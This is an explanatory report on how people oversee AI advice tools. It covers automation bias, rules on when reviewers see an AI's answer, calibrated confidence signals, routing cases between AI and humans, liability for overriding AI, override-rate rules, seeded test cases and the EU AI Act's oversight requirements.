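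A loss of skill would weaken blind review in particular, because the blind reader relies only on their own judgement. If lack of practice raised the blind reader's noise from 20 to 30 in the claims example, total error with one blind reader would rise from 264 to 389 when the tool is 30 too high, and from 124 to 249 when it is 5 too high. Blind review would still be much better than having two people follow the bad tool, but it would add far more error when the tool was good, and managers could more easily argue for dropping blind review.

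An organisation could counter this by having everyone take turns at blind review, so that each handler regularly values some claims without the tool. These valuations would both test the tool and keep the handlers in practice. The organisation would also have to tell handlers when a blind valuation turned out to be wrong, so that they could learn from it.

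## Rules on who sees the AI's answer, when, and for which cases

Blind review takes a second person's time. An organisation can get some of the same independence from one person by hiding the AI's answer until that person has decided. It can also choose how much of the AI's output to show and which cases people should handle.

### Deciding before seeing the AI

Suppose a claims handler has to enter a figure before seeing the valuation tool's 140. The handler must read the file to reach a figure, and may find the letter cancelling the operation. The tool's 140 then looks like a discrepancy that needs explaining. A handler who saw 140 first might never have looked for a discrepancy. The rule also records people's own answers, which an organisation needs to calculate w.

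The tool's effect depends largely on what the handler does after seeing its figure. A good tool doesn't help a handler who always sticks to their own figure. If the tool is bad, a handler who drops their own figure as soon as 140 appears has no protection from its errors.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the rule on 199 online participants who were not professionals. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others faced a cognitive forcing function, a step meant to stop people from accepting advice automatically. Depending on the version, they had to choose an ingredient before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

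| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps made people less likely to follow bad advice, but overall accuracy hardly changed, so people probably also rejected more good advice. When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing step still did much worse than people without AI. The three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works best. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most, and participants tended to dislike the designs that protected them best.

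Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, ran a similar comparison with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 dog X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight had to record their own before seeing the AI's.

| | Saw the AI first | Decided first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Agreement between radiologists (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.55 | 0.49 |
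| Accuracy on the clearest findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on the clearest findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer made the radiologists more independent of the AI and left more noise between their diagnoses. It slightly improved accuracy when the AI was wrong and slightly reduced it when the AI was right, so overall accuracy barely changed. The AI alone scored 94%. After seeing its answers, the radiologists who had decided first changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. They took no longer over each X-ray than the other group, perhaps because they gave the AI's answers little thought.

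### An AI that stops working

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues got a less encouraging result in a trial published in November 2026, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before hearing each recording. The other half gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could change theirs.

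The doctors' accuracy fell from about 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Only six of the 48 reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly.

In the last block, the AI was always wrong. Doctors who had decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had seen the AI's answer first. Because there were only two possible answers, every mistake meant agreeing with the AI, so doctors who had decided first agreed with it 48% of the time and the others 35%.

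The recordings had not become noticeably harder, since the initial answers of the doctors who decided first did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks. Their answers became less accurate when they revised them.

But the evidence that deciding first made things worse is weak. Each group had only 24 doctors, and their scores varied widely. The 12.5-percentage-point gap in the last block is about 1.75 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The two groups were about equally accurate over all four blocks, so the trial is better evidence that deciding first did not help than that it did harm.

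The clearest difference from the veterinary experiment is that the doctors were more willing to revise their answers. The veterinary radiologists almost never changed their minds, so their first answers protected them from the AI's mistakes. The doctors revised often enough to lose that protection. They were less experienced, and 46% reported no professional experience, although Schlicker and colleagues found that experience did not affect the results. Revising was also easier for the doctors because they had only one yes-or-no answer to reconsider, whereas the veterinary radiologists had just answered questions about 33 findings.

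The advertised accuracy may matter too. As the AI got worse, the doctors' confidence in their own answers fell before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the doctors blamed themselves for the disagreements. Deciding first could have made this worse, because when a supposedly 96% accurate AI contradicts an answer the doctor has already committed to, it looks like proof that the doctor was wrong. After many such contradictions, the doctor may well stop trusting their own ears.

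In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra sign of malfunction, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from the AI's wrong answers and how much from the mismatched pictures.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

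Logging doctors' first answers can still be useful if someone other than the doctor reviews them. Suppose doctors alone are right on 75% of recordings and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Their first answers differ from the AI's on 30% of recordings when the AI is right 90% of the time, and on 75% when it is always wrong. A hospital tracking the rate of disagreement would see it more than double, even without knowing any patient's correct diagnosis. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect malfunctions than a doctor treating one patient at a time.

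### Explanations, confidence levels and coarse signals

Developers often add explanations hoping that people will notice when the AI's reasoning is wrong. In the experiment with meals, the explanation included a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. When the AI was wrong, the main ingredient was missing from the list. Participants could have caught the mistake by comparing the list with the photograph, but few did. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people treat an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent and don't study its content.

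Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI if they make its answers easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which they did so only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task unaided. If a valuation tool shows "includes planned operation" beside its figure of 140, the handler has only one thing to look for in the file. Checking a chart of the twenty factors that most influenced the figure would take longer than adding up the bills.

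More information can also lead people to disregard AI advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes a field study of three radiology departments that used AI. In two of them, radiologists stopped considering the AI's results because reconciling them with their own was too demanding.

A confidence level takes less time to read than an explanation, and it can help people decide which answers to doubt. It has to be calibrated to do this, meaning that, for example, about 70% of the cases marked "70% likely" turn out to be true. Labels based on confidence can strongly affect what people report. The veterinary radiologists could see the AI's confidence in each finding, and a red triangle appeared if it reached 60%. Those who saw the AI's answer before deciding reported 20% of the findings just below that threshold (55% to 59%) and 48% of those just above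 it (60% to 65%). Among those who decided before seeing it, the increase was smaller, from 25% to 40%.

A few points of extra confidence cannot justify a jump from 20% to 48%, so most of the jump must come from the triangle. Whoever sets the threshold therefore considerably influences the diagnoses. The radiologists had some reason to rely on the triangle because their instructions warned that the confidence figures might not be true probabilities.

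People judge about as accurately with a coarse AI signal as with an exact probability, if they know what the signal means. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal and colleagues asked paid online participants to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. For some statements, participants saw the AI's calibrated probability. For others, they saw only one of three values, 24%, 57% or 81%, each the average for a group of statements. This "stoplight" display resembles the low, medium and high categories of many court risk scores. Participants were right 72.3% of the time with the exact probability and 72.5% with the stoplight, a difference easily explained by chance.

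### Better AI and less effort

People may also pay less attention when they know an AI is accurate. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models this as a choice about effort. Suppose a recruiter can always find the right decision by studying a CV carefully, but finds the work as unpleasant as a 20% risk of being wrong. With an AI that is wrong 25% of the time, the recruiter studies every CV and makes no mistakes. With an AI that is wrong 15% of the time, the recruiter accepts its answers and makes the same mistakes as the AI. In this example the more accurate AI leads to worse decisions, though an AI that was never wrong would remove the problem.

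Dell'Acqua tested the idea with 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 job applications and knew how accurate their AI was. Those with an AI that was right about 85% of the time spent less time on each application and made worse decisions than those with one that was right about 75% of the time. The difference in the accuracy of their decisions was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that also counted how confident the recruiters were, not on the share of correct decisions. Both groups did better than recruiters without AI. It would therefore be rash for a firm to buy a less accurate tool because of this result, but a gain in the tool's accuracy may not improve the firm's decisions by the same amount.

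The fact-checkers also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%. But this barely reduced the quality of their own findings, and they were still more accurate when they could see the AI's probability. The harm from the lost effort seems to depend on how much a person's own investigation would have added.

### Which cases to automate

If people add little on cases where the AI is confident, an organisation could let the AI decide those cases and send people the rest. It is hard to know how confident the AI should be before it decides alone. Testing every combination of thresholds and displays would take too many experiments, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for one measurement, which economists call a sufficient statistic, that would let them predict the results of them all.

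Their curve, V(x), gives the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing the AI's estimate, x, of the probability that it is true. An AI deciding alone would choose the more likely answer, so its accuracy would be x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Comparing V(x) with that accuracy shows whether the person or the AI should decide.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI decides alone | Person decides after seeing it |
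|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

To estimate the curve, the researchers showed 1,501 people 30 statements each, along with probabilities from GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. They plotted how often people were right at each probability and smoothed the result. People did better than the AI when it gave a probability between 33% and 69%. Outside that range, they did worse than the AI and gave its answer too little weight.

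The curve also predicts how accurate people will be when they see less information. In an equal mixture of statements at 24% and 81%, people who know which is which are right 73% and 79% of the time, or 76% on average. If they know only the average probability, about 52%, they are near the bottom of the curve and will be right about 62% of the time. V(x) is convex, meaning it curves upward like a bowl, so on this task, hiding the AI's probability from a person who has to decide never improves average accuracy.

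This prediction assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how it is worded or which statements lie behind it. The researchers tested this assumption by using the curve to predict the results of five policies and then trying the policies on new participants.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
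| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see the stoplight | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the AI's probability | 67.3% | 68.9% |

All the predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the actual results. The largest error was for people working without the AI, who did better than predicted, probably because the statements that are easy for the AI are also somewhat easier for people.

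The best policy lets the AI decide cases when it is confident and sends uncertain cases to people. People too often overrule confident predictions they are shown, but on uncertain cases they can look things up. This policy did better than letting the AI decide everything, which would have given 73.3%. Nearly all of the gain came from dividing the cases well. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain cases made almost no difference, since a figure near 50% is little help.

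Agarwal and colleagues then used the same curve to estimate what a newer model would change. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, judged 86.4% of statements correctly by itself when it could search the web. The best policy would send people only 13.9% of the statements, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, and would improve on Sol's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. If people had to decide every statement while seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The researchers examined 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes and found that the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them, so Sol is probably more accurate than these figures suggest.

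They did not test new participants with Sol, so the estimate assumes that people would respond to its probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. More importantly, the participants were ordinary American adults recruited online. Professionals know more about their cases and, as the chest X-ray experiment suggests, may use advice differently, so their curve could have another shape.

The method also works best when the person and the AI have different information. The fact-checkers' own assessments were only weakly correlated with the AI's. A radiologist and an AI that read the same X-ray have much more information in common, and a 57% from the AI may then mean different things depending on what the radiologist has already seen. An insurer using the method to decide which claims to investigate, for example, would have to estimate the curve from data on its own handlers and from claims whose true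 status it eventually learned.

Automating the cases where the AI is confident carries a further risk if the AI deteriorates, as the one in the heart-sound trial did. Its confidence would no longer match its accuracy, and its confident mistakes would take effect without anyone seeing them. Sending a random sample of the automated cases to people for blind review would give the organisation a chance of noticing the deterioration.

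### AI in Swedish breast screening

Breast screening in Sweden shows how rules on order, disclosure and allocation can work together. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there, and the second can see the first one's assessment. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) sets out the trial's rules. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each score.

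| Risk score | Number of radiologists | What they saw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | The score |
| 8 or 9 | One | The score, then marks on suspicious areas after a first reading without them |
| 10 | Two | The same as for 8 or 9 |

The radiologists had instructions to recall women whose examinations were in the highest-risk 1% for further tests, unless the AI had obviously raised a false alarm. Unlike the best fact-checking policy, these rules left no case entirely to the AI.

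Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading. The rest were found later, between screenings, at a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading. The difference between these rates was not statistically significant, but the result was enough to show that screening with AI support was not appreciably worse. AI support also did not raise the rate of false alarms, as both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

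AI support also reduced the radiologists' workload. Among the first 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues counted about 1.2 readings per examination with it and 2.1 without it, a reduction of 44%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method.

The trial tested the rules together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the marks, the second reader for high-risk cases or the instruction to recall. Radiologists saw the risk score before they looked at the images, and a low score may have made some less careful. If so, other parts of the arrangement more than offset this. All the readings took place at one centre, where most of the radiologists had years of experience in breast imaging.

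The same kind of advice can have the opposite effect in another setting. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Showing them an AI's advice lowered the share of cancers they detected from 81% to 75% and raised the share of healthy women they correctly cleared from 67% to 86%. Without AI, the radiologists had evidently become quicker to suspect cancer because so many of the women had it. The AI was set up for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and its advice moved the radiologists back toward the standards used there.

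Screening programmes can also keep the AI's answer from the radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. This keeps the radiologists' readings independent of the AI but doesn't reduce the number of readings they do.

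### Checking a judgement for consistency

An AI can also help without assessing the case. *Mitigating Subjectivity in Peer Review via Artificial Intelligence* (Gouk and Shah) describes a check of this kind at a leading AI research conference in 2022. Reviewers scored each paper on eight criteria and then gave an overall score. This leaves room for a form of pattern noise, in which two reviewers who agree on every criterion still disagree overall because, say, one cares more about originality and the other about rigour.

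The software learned from all the reviews how criteria scores usually translate into an overall score, then calculated an overall score from each reviewer's criteria scores. In 177 reviews, this differed from the reviewer's actual overall score by at least 2 points on a 10-point scale, and by as much as 7. The organisers notified the editors responsible for those reviews.

The software did not judge whether a paper was good, so it could not pass on a mistaken view of the paper's quality. A flag was only a reason to look at a review again, since the reviewer might have spotted a fatal flaw that none of the eight criteria covered, or the usual way of weighing the criteria might be wrong. Gouk and Shah report how many reviews the software flagged, but not whether the flags led to better decisions.

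An insurer could ask handlers to rate the injury, the treatment costs and the lost earnings before valuing a claim, and then flag any valuation that did not fit the ratings. This would catch a handler who had mistakenly valued a serious injury below a minor one, but not one who had missed the cancellation letter, because the inflated total would fit the inflated rating for treatment costs.

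## Accountability, liability and the cost of disagreeing with the AI

A claims handler may suspect the valuation tool is wrong and still use its figure, because a mistake is easier to defend if they followed the tool than if they overrode it. How closely people follow an AI therefore depends partly on what happens to them when they disagree with it.

### How blame changes a decision

McLaughlin and Spiess describe two effects of an AI recommendation. It gives the professional information, which changes what they believe about the case. It also makes the consequences of an error worse for the professional if they went against the AI than if they agreed with it. Those consequences may include an audit, a lawsuit or a public outcry. They may also be psychological, since people tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and they measure the loss against the recommendation.

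Suppose a handler must approve or refuse an operation for an injured driver, and the tool recommends refusing. The handler was 75% sure that the operation was justified, but the tool has a good record, so its recommendation reasonably lowers this to 55%. If either wrong decision causes a loss of 10, the expected loss is 4.5 from approving (45% of 10) and 5.5 from refusing, so the handler should approve.

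Now suppose that a wrong decision against the tool costs the handler 15, while one that agrees with it still costs 10. The expected cost of approving rises to 6.75, so the handler refuses. Over 100 claims like this one, the insurer gets 55 wrong decisions instead of 45. In general, a professional departs from the AI only when their confidence that it is wrong exceeds this threshold:

threshold = cost of an error against the AI / (cost of an error against the AI + cost of an error with it)

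If wrongly overriding the tool costs the same as wrongly following it, a handler minimises expected cost by overriding when more than 50% sure that the tool is wrong. If a wrong override costs 15 and wrongly following costs 10, the threshold rises to 60%. The penalty makes no difference to a handler who is 70% sure, but it reverses the decision of anyone who is between 50% and 60% sure, so it matters most in hard cases. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, in their model, the extra cost never improves decisions and can leave people worse off than if they had received no recommendation.

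The extra penalty for disagreeing with the AI often applies in one direction only. A judge who releases a defendant against advice may face an outcry if the defendant commits a crime, but nobody observes what a detained defendant would have done if free. Similarly, doctors are unlikely to face a malpractice suit for ordering an unnecessary test. Suppose a missed brain bleed counts as a loss of 90 and an unnecessary scan as a loss of 10. A doctor should then order the scan whenever the chance of a bleed is above 10%. If ignoring an AI's warning raises the loss from a miss to 135, the doctor will order the scan whenever the chance is above about 7%.

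McLaughlin and Spiess assume in their model that professionals otherwise use advice correctly and want the same results as their employer. They accept that pressure to comply may improve decisions when professionals' aims differ from their employer's. This pressure might also help people who give accurate advice too little weight, though it would push them toward the AI's mistakes too.

### Giving advice less often

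One remedy is for the AI to make no recommendation when it is unsure, so the professional has nothing to contradict. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that if professionals face no penalty when the AI makes no recommendation, some policy of this kind does at least as well as the person alone and the AI alone. They also suggest giving the recommendation that professionals are more afraid to contradict less often. For example, if judges will not risk releasing anyone the tool recommends detaining, the tool should recommend detention in fewer cases. Even hiding borderline risk scores can help, although it discards information.

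Hiding the AI's probability did not help the online fact-checkers. They did not have to worry about their careers or lawsuits if they disagreed with the AI, so they only lost information. Hiding the probability is more useful where professionals have reason to fear the consequences of disagreeing.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested selective advice in an online experiment. Participants made 25 hiring decisions with recommendations from randomly assigned algorithms. The most successful algorithm was designed to improve the decisions people were unsure about, on the assumption that they follow advice only in those cases. People who used it did better than people without advice and better than the best algorithm alone. These results support selective recommendations, but the experiment did not vary the penalty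 for ignoring advice, so it does not show how blame affects their effectiveness.

### Accountable for what?

Accountability means expecting to have to justify one's conduct to someone. In a thesis on the subject, Wilkins notes that researchers have mostly studied accountability between people, and have done surprisingly little work on people who work with automation.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared several forms of accountability in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), again using students on a simulated flight with an automated aid. Students held accountable for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Holding them accountable for response speed, or for how well they tracked a moving target, did not reduce these errors. This makes sense, because students could respond faster by obeying the aid but had to check it to be more accurate.

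Accountability also helped in a simulated combat task in which 52 students had to tell friends from enemies. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports that students made more mistakes with a 60% reliable aid than with an 80% reliable one, unless they were accountable for their performance.

The results for professionals are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable for how they used the automation did check it more often and make fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* describes the same pattern among students and commercial pilots. But researchers can't randomly assign a feeling of accountability, so the pilots who felt it may simply have been more careful people.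 Airline pilots are also already responsible for their passengers' lives, so having to justify themselves to an experimenter may have added little.

### When the AI's answer stays on file

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested whether a permanent record makes people more reluctant to disagree with AI. Six radiologists decided whether each of 90 chest X-rays called for a follow-up scan. They read the same X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, first without AI and then with what they believed were three different AI programs. The researchers had chosen the AI's answers themselves and made 12 of them wrong.

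In one session, the researchers told the radiologists that they would not save the AI's results. In the other two AI sessions, they said they would save the results, and in the last of these a box also marked the area the AI supposedly found suspicious. The table gives the error rates on the 12 X-rays with wrong AI answers, excluding one radiologist who did not fully believe the cover story.

| | No AI | AI result deleted | AI result kept | AI result kept, with box |
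|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary follow-up for a healthy patient | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% | 80.5% |
| No follow-up for a patient with cancer | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% | 20.7% |

The radiologists made more errors of both kinds when they believed the AI's result would stay on file, but only the increase in unnecessary follow-ups was statistically significant. With five radiologists, the differences were roughly two readings in 40 and one in 20. Wrong advice had a much larger effect, even when the radiologists thought the result would be deleted. But the experiment may understate the effect of keeping records in a real hospital, because the radiologists could not be sued over these readings. The session with the box always came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

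Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, explained the fear of disagreeing with the AI in The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* (2023). A radiologist may be right to disagree a hundred times, but after one mistake, "that one time is now in the patient's file".

### How mock jurors judge disagreement

Members of the same team later tested whether the fear was justified. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people, acting as jurors, read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI, reports in *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* that 72.9% held the radiologist liable for missing the bleed when the AI had found it, compared with 50.0% when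 the AI had missed it too. For cancer, the shares were 78.7% and 63.5%.

The brain-bleed figures have a ratio of nearly 1.5 to 1, similar to the costs of 15 and 10 in the invented example. The comparison is loose because these jurors judged only missed diagnoses, not the unnecessary scans radiologists order when they wrongly follow a warning. Still, the results give radiologists a reason to act on almost any warning. Michael Bernstein, the lead researcher, pointed out that missing something the AI found could be legally worse for a radiologist than missing it without any AI.

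The share of jurors who held the radiologist liable for missing the bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8% when they learned that half of the AI's warnings were false alarms. A trial concerns one warning that proved correct, but jurors who know the false alarm rate can also consider the many others that a radiologist rightly dismissed. A hospital could therefore make justified disagreement with the AI safer for radiologists by measuring and recording its error rates.

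Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a 2026 experiment in which nearly 300 mock jurors considered a missed brain bleed that caused irreversible damage. The radiologist's mistake and the patient's harm were the same in both versions of the case, but the radiologist reviewed the scan once in one version and twice in the other. Nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after a single review, compared with 53% after two.

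This gives hospitals a legal reason to require two readings, even if the extra reading does little for patients. It is unknown whether a double reading would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality, according to the health-care publication AJMC (2026). People reading a short description of a case may decide differently from a real jury that hears expert witnesses. Bernstein says in Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that public perceptions of AI are changing quickly, so the percentages may not hold for long.

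### Professional, employer or developer

Liability also affects how accurate the AI is. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models a developer that chooses an AI's accuracy and price, and a user who decides whether to buy it and how much effort to put into their own judgement. A mistake harms a third person, such as a patient. If users know how accurate the AI is, the best liability rule makes users pay for all the harm.

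Holding the clinic liable can still give the developer a reason to improve its AI, because the clinic will pay more for a product that reduces its damages. Suppose a clinic expects to pay 100 a year in damages without AI, 70 with a basic AI and 50 with a better one. It would pay up to 30 a year for the basic AI and up to 50 for the better one, so the developer can earn 20 more by improving the product.

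This no longer works if the clinic overestimates the AI. If it believes that the basic version is as good as the better one, it will pay 50 for either, and the developer has no reason to improve the product. Making the developer pay half the damages would cost it 35 with the basic version and 25 with the better one, so improving the product would be worth 10 to the developer. Making the developer pay all the damages would restore the full incentive of 20, but would leave the clinic with no financial reason to check the AI's answers.

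Obidzinski and Oytana reach a similar conclusion with a general model. When users overestimate the AI's accuracy, sharing liability with the developer can improve the AI, and under some conditions it also leads users to exercise more judgement. The result has exceptions, and developers may spend too much on accuracy if users overestimate the benefit of each improvement. The model also treats the AI's prediction and the user's judgement as separate tasks. For example, the AI might predict whether a patient has cancer, while the doctor works out whether treatment would help. The doctor's effort in the model therefore does not include checking the AI's diagnosis for mistakes, although most safeguards against automation bias are meant to encourage such checking.

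The model does not include a separate employer, although the employer usually buys the tool and decides how much time staff have to check it. A claims handler could not personally pay for many $100,000 mistakes. Obidzinski and Oytana cite earlier work by Hay and Spier, who found that when a user cannot pay for all the harm, it may be best for the manufacturer to cover the rest. Similar reasoning favours making employers pay for their staff's mistakes. However, an employer that pays can still choose to discipline only the handlers who disagreed with the tool, which would recreate the pressure to defer to it.

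### Can heavier liability backfire?

Critics of heavier personal liability worry that professionals will respond by following the AI blindly or by rejecting it altogether. The threshold formula shows how either could happen.

| Cost of an error with the AI | Cost of an error against the AI | How sure the professional must be that the AI is wrong before departing from it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
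| 40 | 40 | 50% |
| 10 | 40 | 80% |
| 40 | 10 | 20% |

Penalising all errors equally gives professionals more reason to investigate, but leaves the threshold for overriding the AI at a 50% chance that it is wrong. If courts mainly punish those who ignored the AI, professionals will follow it even when they are fairly sure it is wrong. If courts instead treat reliance on a machine as negligence, professionals will reject its advice whenever they have modest doubts. They may also avoid opening the tool, which leaves no record of a disagreement.

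The evidence for excessive deference is stronger. The mock jurors punished radiologists for missing what the AI had found, and bail judges followed more recommendations to detain just before an election, with little change in misconduct. It is less clear how often fear of liability makes professionals reject AI advice altogether.

### Rules for agreeing and overriding

Employers can make it easier or harder for staff to disagree with the AI without waiting for the courts. One way to compare their rules is to ask how a busy handler could satisfy each one with the least effort.

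| Rule | Easiest way to satisfy it | Experimental evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons for overrides only | Accept the tool's figure | Little or none that isolates the rule |
| Written reasons for agreeing and overriding | Write a stock phrase on every claim | Indirect, from accountability for accuracy |
| Maximum override rate | Stop overriding near the limit | Little or none |
| Minimum override rate | Make trivial changes | Little or none |
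| Logging every answer | Stay close to the tool if managers examine only disagreements | Small experiment on keeping AI results |
| Speed quota | Accept figures without reading the file | Indirect, from time pressure and accountability for speed |
| Seeded test cases | Check every file, or learn to recognise the tests | Indirect, from accountability for accuracy |

Having to write a reason adds a burden to every override, including the correct ones. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider this kind of burden. Suppose a handler counts any wrong decision as a loss of 10 points and filling in the form as a loss of 2. The handler will then override only when at least 60% sure that the tool is wrong. If filling in the form counted as a loss of more than 10, the handler would accept a figure they knew was wrong. Requiring equally demanding reasons for agreeing puts the same burden on both choices,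 so the threshold returns to 50%.

But writing reasons on every claim takes time, and the reasons may be unreliable. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots sometimes remembered seeing signs that had not been there. Evidence that someone else can check, such as the page number of the letter cancelling the operation, would be better. An insurer could limit the paperwork by asking for it on a random sample of claims, whether or not the handler agreed with the tool.

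Making overrides somewhat harder does not necessarily prevent good ones. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County resisted faulty risk scores even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. This requirement may still have discouraged other justified overrides.

Targets for override rates are harder to defend. Suppose an insurer limits overrides to 5% of claims, and an update then makes the tool wrong on 15%. Handlers who respect the limit must leave wrong figures on at least 10% of claims. A minimum rate would force them to invent disagreements with a good tool. The override rate is also a poor measure of the quality of overrides, as the comparison of bail judges showed, but a sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating.

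To find out whether AI advice helps, an organisation needs to log people's own answers, the AI's answers and the final decisions. But the log can discourage disagreement if managers open it only after an expensive mistake, because they would then find the overrides that went wrong and overlook those that prevented a loss. Baird feared the same would happen with patients' files. Reviewing a random sample of agreements and overrides would be fairer, and managers would learn more about the tool.

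Under a speed quota, even looking for a reason to disagree with the AI puts a handler behind. At twelve claims an hour, each claim gets five minutes, so a handler who spends 20 minutes finding the cancellation letter has used up the time for four claims. The pathology experts gave the AI's predictions more weight when they had only ten seconds per image, and making students accountable for speed did not reduce their automation errors. Neither experiment tested workplace quotas, but both suggest that rewarding speed is a poor way to encourage checking.

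Seeded test cases are cases with known answers that an organisation mixes into ordinary work. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. An insurer could do the same with old claims, showing a wrong figure from the tool on some and a right figure on others. It would need both kinds, because a handler who rejected every figure would pass a test that contained only wrong ones.

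The tests must be frequent enough, or the penalty for failing them large enough, to make checking worthwhile. Suppose that reading a file properly takes a handler one unit of effort, and that failing a test carries a penalty equivalent to 50 units. If 2% of files are tests containing a wrong figure, a handler who never checks loses an average of one unit per file (2% of 50). That equals the effort of checking, so checking is only just worthwhile. Handlers must also be unable to tell the tests from real claims, or they will check only the tests.

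Seeded cases measure an office's performance much more precisely than an individual's. A handler who catches 14 of 20 wrong figures has a success rate of 70%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which is too imprecise for ranking colleagues. Thirty handlers with 20 tests each provide 600 results, enough to estimate the office's average with a standard error of about two points.

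## What laws and regulators require of human review

Laws on AI advice rarely require evidence of whether reviewers catch errors, such as results from seeded tests of claims handlers who use the valuation tool. Most require a competent person who is able to step in, and an organisation can comply even if that person never notices an error.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. Others are used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, predicting reoffending and assisting judges. The claims handlers' tool would probably not count as high-risk, because valuing road-injury claims is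 not on the list.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that classification depends on a system's intended purpose, so a company cannot escape the high-risk category by putting a person in charge of the system. The EU AI Act does exempt AI that performs only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, or improves work that a person has already finished, as long as it doesn't profile people. An AI that tidies the wording of a completed assessment might therefore be exempt, while one that proposes the assessment is much less likely to be.

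The main rule on oversight is *Article 14*, in the European Commission's current text. It requires providers, the companies that develop or sell high-risk systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect malfunctions, interpret the output, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

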